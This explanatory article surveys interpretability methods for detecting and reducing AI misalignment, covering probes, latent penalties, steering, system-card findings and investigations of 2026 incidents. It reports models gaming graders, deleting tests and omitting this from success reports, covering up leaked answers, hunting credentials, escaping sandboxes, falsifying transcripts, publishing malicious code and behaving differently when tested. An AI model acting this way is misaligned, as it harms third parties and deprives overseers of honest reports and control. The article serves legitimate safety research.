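Here z is a latent's strength in the model being trained, and z₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original. A latent that rises from 2 to 5 adds 9 to the sum, while one that falls from 2 to 1 adds nothing. For latents that become weaker as a model becomes misaligned, the penalty applies to decreases instead of increases.

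The 20 latents were chosen by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after training on bad financial advice, then checking by steering that each one could cause and reduce misalignment. With the same 20 latents, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful training data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the training task fell by 4.1%. That task was to give bad advice in one field, so the model had to learn to do this without the general misalignment that usually comes with it. Latents chosen only by how much they had changed, without the steering check, gave a partial reduction at best. In this comparison, the penalty also had a better trade-off than preventative steering or inoculation prompting.

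### Rewards from internal readings

Developers can also use internal readings to change the reward. In theory, feedback training with a penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers are equally likely and equally good, but raters enjoy flattery and give the flattering answer 2 points and the plain one 1. If β is 1, training makes the flattering answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other. A developer with an internal measure of flattery, s, can subtract it:

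r′ = r − λs

If λ is 1, and s is 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the plain one, both answers now earn 1 point and remain equally likely. Bhalla and colleagues tested such corrections by altering about 5% of Llama 3.1 8B's training data to teach the model habits such as overconfidence. Subtracting an internal score from the reward substantially reduced the habits, as did steering and inoculation prompting.

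In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims, using readings of its activations as the main part of the reward. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first checked claims in Gemma's answers with a web search, and they trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. Whenever a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes, trained on Gemini's judgements of such responses, scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

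The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the change in Gemma's own writing. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from resolving the flagged mistakes. Inserting corrections from the untrained model reduced false claims by about 31%, so much of the benefit came from running the probes during use.

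The model lost little ability in training. Its scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, and its score on the tenth, the general knowledge test MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. It also made as many factual claims per answer as before, so it hadn't simply become more cautious.

This is still a kind of feedback training, since the probes imitate another model's ratings. Their main advantage is price. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search throughout. Prasad and colleagues did not run the Gemini version, so the experiment does not show whether the probes train a model as well as the grader they imitate.

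In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) kept the language model's weights fixed and trained a small separate network to steer the model. At each token, this network reads the activation and picks one SAE latent to strengthen. Its training rewards good final outputs, such as correct answers. On Gemma 2 2B, the method raised accuracy on MMLU from 52.1% to 55.4%.

Nearly all of that gain came from putting answers in the right format. In a matched comparison, restricting the model's answers to the letters A to D gave 55.19%, and the steering network reached 55.55%. On a test of refusing harmful requests, the network raised the score from 41.5 to 49.1, but always strengthening the most active latent gave 48.0. The network had a clearer advantage on questions about social groups that could not be answered from the information given. Accuracy there rose from 60.2% to 65.9%,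 and the simpler rules did not help. The method also records which latent the network chose at every token. But latents selected for MMLU made the model worse at maths, so a network trained for one task may make the model worse at another.

### Practice in stating principles

Experiments with the Jacobian lens suggested that models do some of their reasoning in the J-space, which represents words they might say. If so, changing what a model would say when asked to reflect should also change how it acts when it isn't asked to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5.

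The researchers had Haiku start 10,000 tasks, stopped it partway through each one, and asked a question such as whether there were principles it should be thinking about. When Haiku wrote its reflections, its prompt included 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles from the prompt and fine-tuned Haiku to write the same reflections without them. They trained it only on the reflections, not on the work before them.

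Haiku was tested without being interrupted. In one test, it had to summarise an agent's progress from each of 27 long transcripts, in which the agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one by editing the code. On a scale from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real, Haiku's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees, the average fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

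After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens readouts for these tests. Removing 176 directions related to these words raised the trained model's score on the faked bugs from 0.07 to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so most of the improvement depended on those directions. In the role-plays, a similar removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so the directions seem to account for only part of the improvement there.

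The result of the faked-bug test has a simpler possible explanation. Some of the practice reflections identified the model's own earlier actions as deceptive, and the model could naturally make the same kind of admission in a progress summary. This objection applies less to the role-plays. Gurnee and colleagues compared the trained model with the original Haiku, not with one given ordinary feedback training for honesty, so it is unclear which kind of training would work better. Their description of the experiment also includes no scores for general ability. The training used only text, but they got the idea for the method from the lens and used the lens to help explain its effect.

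### The risk of training on a detector

If training rewards a model when a detector finds no sign of an unwanted behaviour in its internals, the model can earn that reward either by stopping the behaviour or by representing it in a form the detector misses. A linear probe reads only one direction out of thousands, and moving the signal to another direction may require a smaller change to the weights than giving up a behaviour that earns reward elsewhere. The developer would then have a model that still misbehaves and a detector that no longer works, which is why Amodei wanted to keep interpretability separate from training, as a test.

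Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw something similar. When they trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It disappeared again when they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model, so the signal behind it was already present by that layer. They searched that layer again and found other latents that could control misalignment, so an auditor who watched only the original 20 could have missed its return. Penalising the new latents as well as the original 20 kept misalignment lower.

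Preventative steering can make a reading of a model's activations misleading, even though it doesn't reward the model for that reading. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, the defended model still scored about 33 for evil after training on the extreme replies, although its activations lay further from the evil direction than the original model's. Someone monitoring that direction would have judged the defended model less evil than the original.

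One proposed answer is to run the probes on a frozen copy of the model. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on the original Gemma as it processed text written by the version in training. The version in training could change the copy's activations only by changing the text. Gemini's separate check of the final answers also found fewer false claims, which suggests that the model had learned the behaviour and not just how to fool the probes. The researchers acknowledge that more training might change this. A frozen copy is also less useful against deception, because probes on it cannot detect an intention that the version in training represents internally but leaves out of its text.

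Developers could also train on some detectors and hold others back. If the behaviour has really gone, the held-out detectors should stop flagging it too. Prasad and colleagues' probes for spotting false claims are a partial example because they played no part in the reward. On the trained model, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all false claims. But detectors trained on the same labels may miss the same cases, so held-out ones would be more informative if they used different data, layers or methods.

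Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) uses probes to detect when a model cheats to obtain a reward. Before training continues, developers could use these probes to find and fix broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating. Keeping the probes' output out of the reward puts less pressure on the model to evade them. Goodfire describes using such methods to stop models from learning to cheat as ongoing research.

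The experiments on these methods all modified copies of existing models, most of them small and open. They do not show how companies train new frontier models, and companies may use such methods without publishing the details. The closest public report concerns inoculation prompting, which *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes as already in use in frontier deployments. Inoculation prompting follows the same idea as preventative steering but does not require access to the model's activations.

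## Evidence from release testing, incidents and models in use

Developers who examine a new model before release have no planted fault to check their findings against. They report most of what they find in *system cards*, the documents on abilities and risks that accompany a model. Anthropic has published much of the work that uses model internals, so most of the evidence comes from a company studying its own Claude models.

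### Good behaviour in recognised tests

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved better than its predecessors on Anthropic's alignment tests, but it also often said that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers could not tell from its answers alone whether it behaved better in general or only when it recognised a test, so they suppressed the directions in its activations that represented being tested and ran the tests again. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, though they generally remained rarer than in earlier models.

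In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used work on evaluation awareness as an example of interpretability with practical impact. Nanda noted that subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another worked. This did not require anything close to a full account of the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more detailed version of the experiment. The company considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release, so it gave access only to selected partners, who use the model to find and fix security flaws. In the alignment tests, an automated auditor invented scenarios and talked to the model. The researchers discarded scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring, then used an NLA to translate the activation at the start of each model turn.

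The model showed evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, usually without mentioning it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The per-turn rate understates how common this was, since unspoken awareness appeared in more than a quarter of conversations. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, the NLA detected it in only seven. The lower rate is reassuring, but being real was not the only way the coding work differed from the audits. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

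In one scenario, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal online market, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused because of the danger of nuclear proliferation and never suggested that the request was a test. The NLA's descriptions, however, identified the request as a safety evaluation. A simple probe for evaluation awareness also flagged this conversation, but overall its readings were noisy and agreed only weakly with the NLA's. The measured rate of awareness therefore depends a good deal on the tool used.

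The researchers then suppressed three directions in an early version of the model: those for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They subtracted each at a tenth of the typical length of an activation, which was about the most they could subtract before the model's outputs became strange. The model spoke less about being tested and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The edited model still misbehaved less than the unedited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

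These results are evidence that the model's good scores did not depend mainly on recognising the test. But such a small edit may have left some of the recognition in place, and it may also have had a broader effect than intended. A model that is less likely to suspect a test may also be less suspicious of the user, which could explain why the largest increase was in helping with misuse.

### Watching a model during training

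Anthropic also used SAE latents to monitor Mythos Preview during its later training, the first time it had done so on this scale. Researchers chose latents that represented concepts such as deception, distress and cheating for reward. They regularly sampled training transcripts and recorded each latent's highest activation in each. The system flagged a transcript if that value fell in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the latent was active for an innocent reason, such as a story about a liar. People then read the most worrying groups.

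With such a threshold, each latent would flag about 1% of transcripts that resembled the reference set, whatever the model was doing. Twenty independent latents would together flag about 18%. The flags are useful for deciding which transcripts to read, but they don't measure how often a model misbehaves.

In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model considered this workaround, which might look sensible to someone reading only the text. The solution was valid, so training would normally reward it. The researchers worried that this could teach the model to ignore a restriction it represented as morally binding, and that this behavior might generalize to other situations, as in emergent misalignment.

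That concern relies on the latent's label, which may not describe how the model used it. In other transcripts, the model's actions were suspicious by themselves. It searched the file system for grading criteria while a "strategic manipulation" latent was active, and in a browser task it opened an application finder to run commands outside the tools it had. Anthropic presented these as a few of many flagged cases. These examples show that the method can find real problems, but not how many it misses.

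The researchers sometimes fixed training problems that the latents revealed, but never used the latents' activity as a reward. This is close to the separation Amodei had proposed.

### Latents that both promote and prevent misconduct

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes pursued a user's goal in ways the user would not have wanted. In one session, the model had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials. It searched the file system for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A latent for security risks became active when the model first inspected that program, and more active during the memory search. So did latents for persisting after failure and for finding a reward. Anthropic suggests that the model's drive to finish the task outweighed its assessment of the risk.

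Weakening the latent most closely tied to the bad behaviour, one for "unsafe and risky code", reduced the search for credentials because the model pursued the task by ordinary means instead. Greatly strengthening the same latent also reduced the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other cases, moderate strengthening increased misconduct and stronger steering reduced it.

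Anthropic infers that such latents represent both an action and its wrongness. A small increase in activity may make the model consider the action, while a large one may make it refuse. The ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" latent all represented unpleasant, intense emotions, which fits this account, although even the closest three had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. If the account is right, detecting high activity in such a latent is not enough for a monitor to distinguish a model that is about to break a rule from one that is about to refuse.

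The researchers also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission or changing a live database when the user had only asked a question. They took real transcripts, cut them off just before the damage, and had the model continue each one many times under different kinds of steering.

| Directions added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
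| Unpleasant emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas, such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" | More | Fewer |

In runs without steering, the actions before a destructive step also showed more activity along the pleasant directions, and less along the other two groups, than the actions before a pause for thought. This agreement with the steering results makes it more plausible that these directions matter in ordinary use. It also complicates the earlier finding that adding "calm" stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from committing blackmail. Blackmail in that scenario resembled desperation, whereas destructive actions in coding seem to come from not stopping to think, so a calmer model might be less likely to commit blackmail but more likely to take destructive actions.

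Examining the model's internals was less helpful for explaining where the behaviour came from. When the researchers gave the same truncated transcripts to a version of the model from before its later training, it already showed much of the misconduct. Later training had increased cheating and overeagerness most, and slightly reduced concealment and destructive actions. The team could not trace these changes to particular latents, partly because a latent's effect on behaviour often changed during training. Searching the training data for key phrases and commands worked better in some cases, and found examples where training had directly rewarded very similar behaviour.

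### Unspoken thoughts about the grader

Some training transcripts suggested that the model was reasoning, without writing it down, about how its work would be graded. In one task, the instructions prohibited macros, small programs that automate steps in a document. The model used them anyway and added a variable, "No_macro_used", that was set to true but had no function in the program. The NLA described the variable as a signal to potential checkers and a trick to hide the code's intent. A careful human reader would probably have guessed this from the variable itself.

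In a second case, which is less obvious from the text, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It later reported success and left out the deletion. The model never mentioned grading, but the NLA's descriptions referred to grading at about 10% of tokens and included a worry about being penalised for deleting tests.

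The SAE latents gave only partial support. One for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. They trusted the NLA because its output mentioned grading at so many tokens, and they suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant latent. That is reasonable, but the prompt said that most of the model's reward came from passing the tests, and an NLA can pick up that theme from the context. The researchers also did not test whether thoughts about grading affected what the model did in these cases.

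The model's internals also helped researchers distinguish an accident from its cover-up. In another session, the model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, so the researchers judged it accidental. Latents for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked number and widened its stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. It discussed the margin in its written reasoning, which is strong evidence of a cover-up. There is weaker evidence that the search was accidental, because that judgement relies on the absence of a signal. Anthropic found such cover-ups only in early versions of the model.

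### Probes and steering in products

Companies also use simple probes in products with millions of users. In papers from January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each described systems in which a probe that needs little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a language model for a closer look. OpenAI uses activation classifiers as a first layer of monitoring, checking every token a model produces and escalating worrying signals.

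Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and that a probe catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones. With that many false alarms, the probe would be useless for blocking requests by itself, but it reduces the traffic that the slower, more accurate language model has to check in the second stage to about 1%. The ten harmful exchanges that the probe misses never reach the second stage, so a better language model would not catch them.

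Anthropic's probes read activations from every layer and assess the user's request together with the model's reply. They screen for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and they held up well against testers' attempts to evade them. Google DeepMind's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, reading only the input and a single middle layer. Such requests are harder to distinguish from legitimate work, and known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method the team tried. Both systems were built to detect misuse by people, not deception by the model itself, and neither paper addresses the possibility that reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade the probes.

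Goodfire's September 2026 probes for *reward hacking*, or cheating to obtain a reward, target the model's own conduct. Goodfire tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents, and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. This category is broad and includes reciting a memorised solution when instructed to solve the problem, so the figures don't mean the models sabotaged their tests in most runs.

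The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by subtracting average activations on simple, artificial code examples. To see what it represented, they looked for ordinary web texts whose activations lay far along it. One was about manufacturers who design computer chips to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an image-processing system that used a signal too faint to notice to hide information it would need later. Neither text resembled the code examples, so the direction is less likely to have merely tracked a quirk of the code.

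Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the chain of thought, and that the probes work well beyond their training data. It describes models as "knowing" when they cheat. The evidence shows a signal that accompanies cheating, which is enough to flag possible cheating but does not establish that the signal causes it.

More controversially, Anthropic also used undisclosed steering in Claude Fable 5 to limit the model's help with frontier AI development. In June 2026, it replaced this with a fallback that users can see. An edit to activations leaves no obvious trace in the answer, a drawback that laboratory experiments rarely consider. A user who gets poor help cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or its developer has restricted it, and neither can an outside researcher measuring the model's abilities.

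### Investigating real incidents

In 2026, several models attacked real computer systems while developers or evaluators were testing their hacking skills. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three such incidents, and it later found a fourth. In each, the model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one to enter a security company's database.

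Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that everything was simulated. Anthropic at first accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

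The most convincing evidence in that assessment came from behavioural experiments. Researchers reran the model from points in the transcript after editing what it had seen. Making it clearer that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed individual tool results to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely than the model had been during the incident to interpret the results as signs of a real system.

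Interpretability analyses added weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state indicated. They also weakly suggested that an internal research model, which had attacked other companies' systems in a separate incident, had rationalised evidence so that it could continue. Both interpretations are consistent with the behavioural experiments, but neither would have been persuasive by itself. The investigation did not identify a single root cause in Mythos 5's training.

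The case still strengthens the argument for looking inside models. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought for sabotage and recklessness, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. An activation monitor would not have to rely on that reasoning, but it is unclear whether it would have done better, because the internal evidence was weak even when examined afterwards. Other safeguards would have worked without an activation monitor. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the filters on its released models would have blocked all three incidents it tested.

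During a hacking test for which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

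AISI's researchers recreated the situation and questioned the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though less prominently. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

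Newer models behaved better in these tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this reflects improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Sonnet 4.5 posed the same problem a year earlier. Behaviour in a recreated scenario cannot easily resolve it, because the recreation is itself a test. A natural next step would be to suppress the model's representations of being tested and run the scenario again. Even if the model then attacked no more often than before, it might still have recognised the test in a way the edit did not remove.

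Investigators cannot always examine a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents running a hacking benchmark at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers couldn't either.

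The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the ones it evaluated. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page one contains the words "activation" or "interpretability". Someone may have examined the model's activations without reporting it, but the public account depends mainly on text that the agents had a motive to alter. OpenAI concluded that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, so the most obvious missing safeguard in this incident was ordinary monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

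### What a missing warning proves

The incidents also show that a clean test result does not rule out severe misalignment. Anthropic audits its models extensively before release, but it acknowledges that these audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as the incidents later showed. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. A tool that reads activations has the same limitation, because it can read only the activations that the chosen tests produce.

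In 2025, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability would not reliably detect deceptive AI. Current tools leave part of every activation unexplained, and nobody can rule out that the deception lies there. Although clear signs of deception are important evidence, researchers who find none may have missed it.

A clean result is more reassuring when the tool is more likely to catch a real problem. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive and a tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool catches 90% of deceptive models, a clean result lowers the probability of deception from 10% to about 1.1%. If it catches only 30%, the probability falls to about 7.2%. Developers know roughly how often their tools catch planted faults, but not how often they catch natural ones, so they cannot do this calculation for a new model.

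The objection also applies to behavioural tests, and Nanda did not conclude that interpretability was useless. An imperfect tool is still valuable if it fails in different cases from the others. Chain-of-thought monitors can fail on persuasive text, and probes can fail on unfamiliar activations, so one may catch a problem that the other misses. Using both helps less if they fail in the same situations.

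Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a broader criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that large AI models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, whose behaviour cannot be reduced to a few simple mechanisms, and that an explanation short enough for a person to understand would leave out most of what the model does. In their view, years of work on neurons and circuits have produced little of practical use. They said researchers should work from the top down, starting with patterns that are spread across many neurons and correspond to behaviour.

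System cards support part of this criticism. The tools that most clearly changed what Anthropic knew about Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview were NLA descriptions, latents used as search terms, and directions computed from contrasting prompts, none of which required a circuit. But top-down methods also read and edit activations, so the criticism applies to only one way of studying internals. Leo Gao's argument for the ambitious approach is that knowing why a method works helps predict when it will fail. The latent for risky code supports his argument, because a simple reading of it suggested an effect that reversed at higher steering strengths.

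Published cases cannot establish how often any of these methods succeeds. Developers choose which transcripts to investigate and which results to publish, and Anthropic's researchers had a reason to present their model and tools favourably. They did publish unflattering results, including the failure to find a root cause for Mythos 5's reasoning. But most explanations in the system cards rest on agreement between the tools and the transcript, with no outside check comparable to the training data that supported the NLA's explanation of language switching in Claude Opus 4.6.

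### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its long-term project of fully explaining how neural networks work was no longer its main aim. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes two practical goals: detecting misalignment that models do not put into words, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier.

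Disappointing results from SAEs had influenced Google DeepMind, but Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models keep doing more of their reasoning internally, developers who read only the models' text will miss more of that reasoning.

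The recent incidents had also created a demand for investigators. Lindsey says the team had put a lot of work into Anthropic's assessments of its own incidents and the one at AISI, because such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which details of the situation influenced it. The team will continue some basic research on how models reason and generalise, and will study models at several levels of abstraction instead of relying on breaking them down completely into parts.
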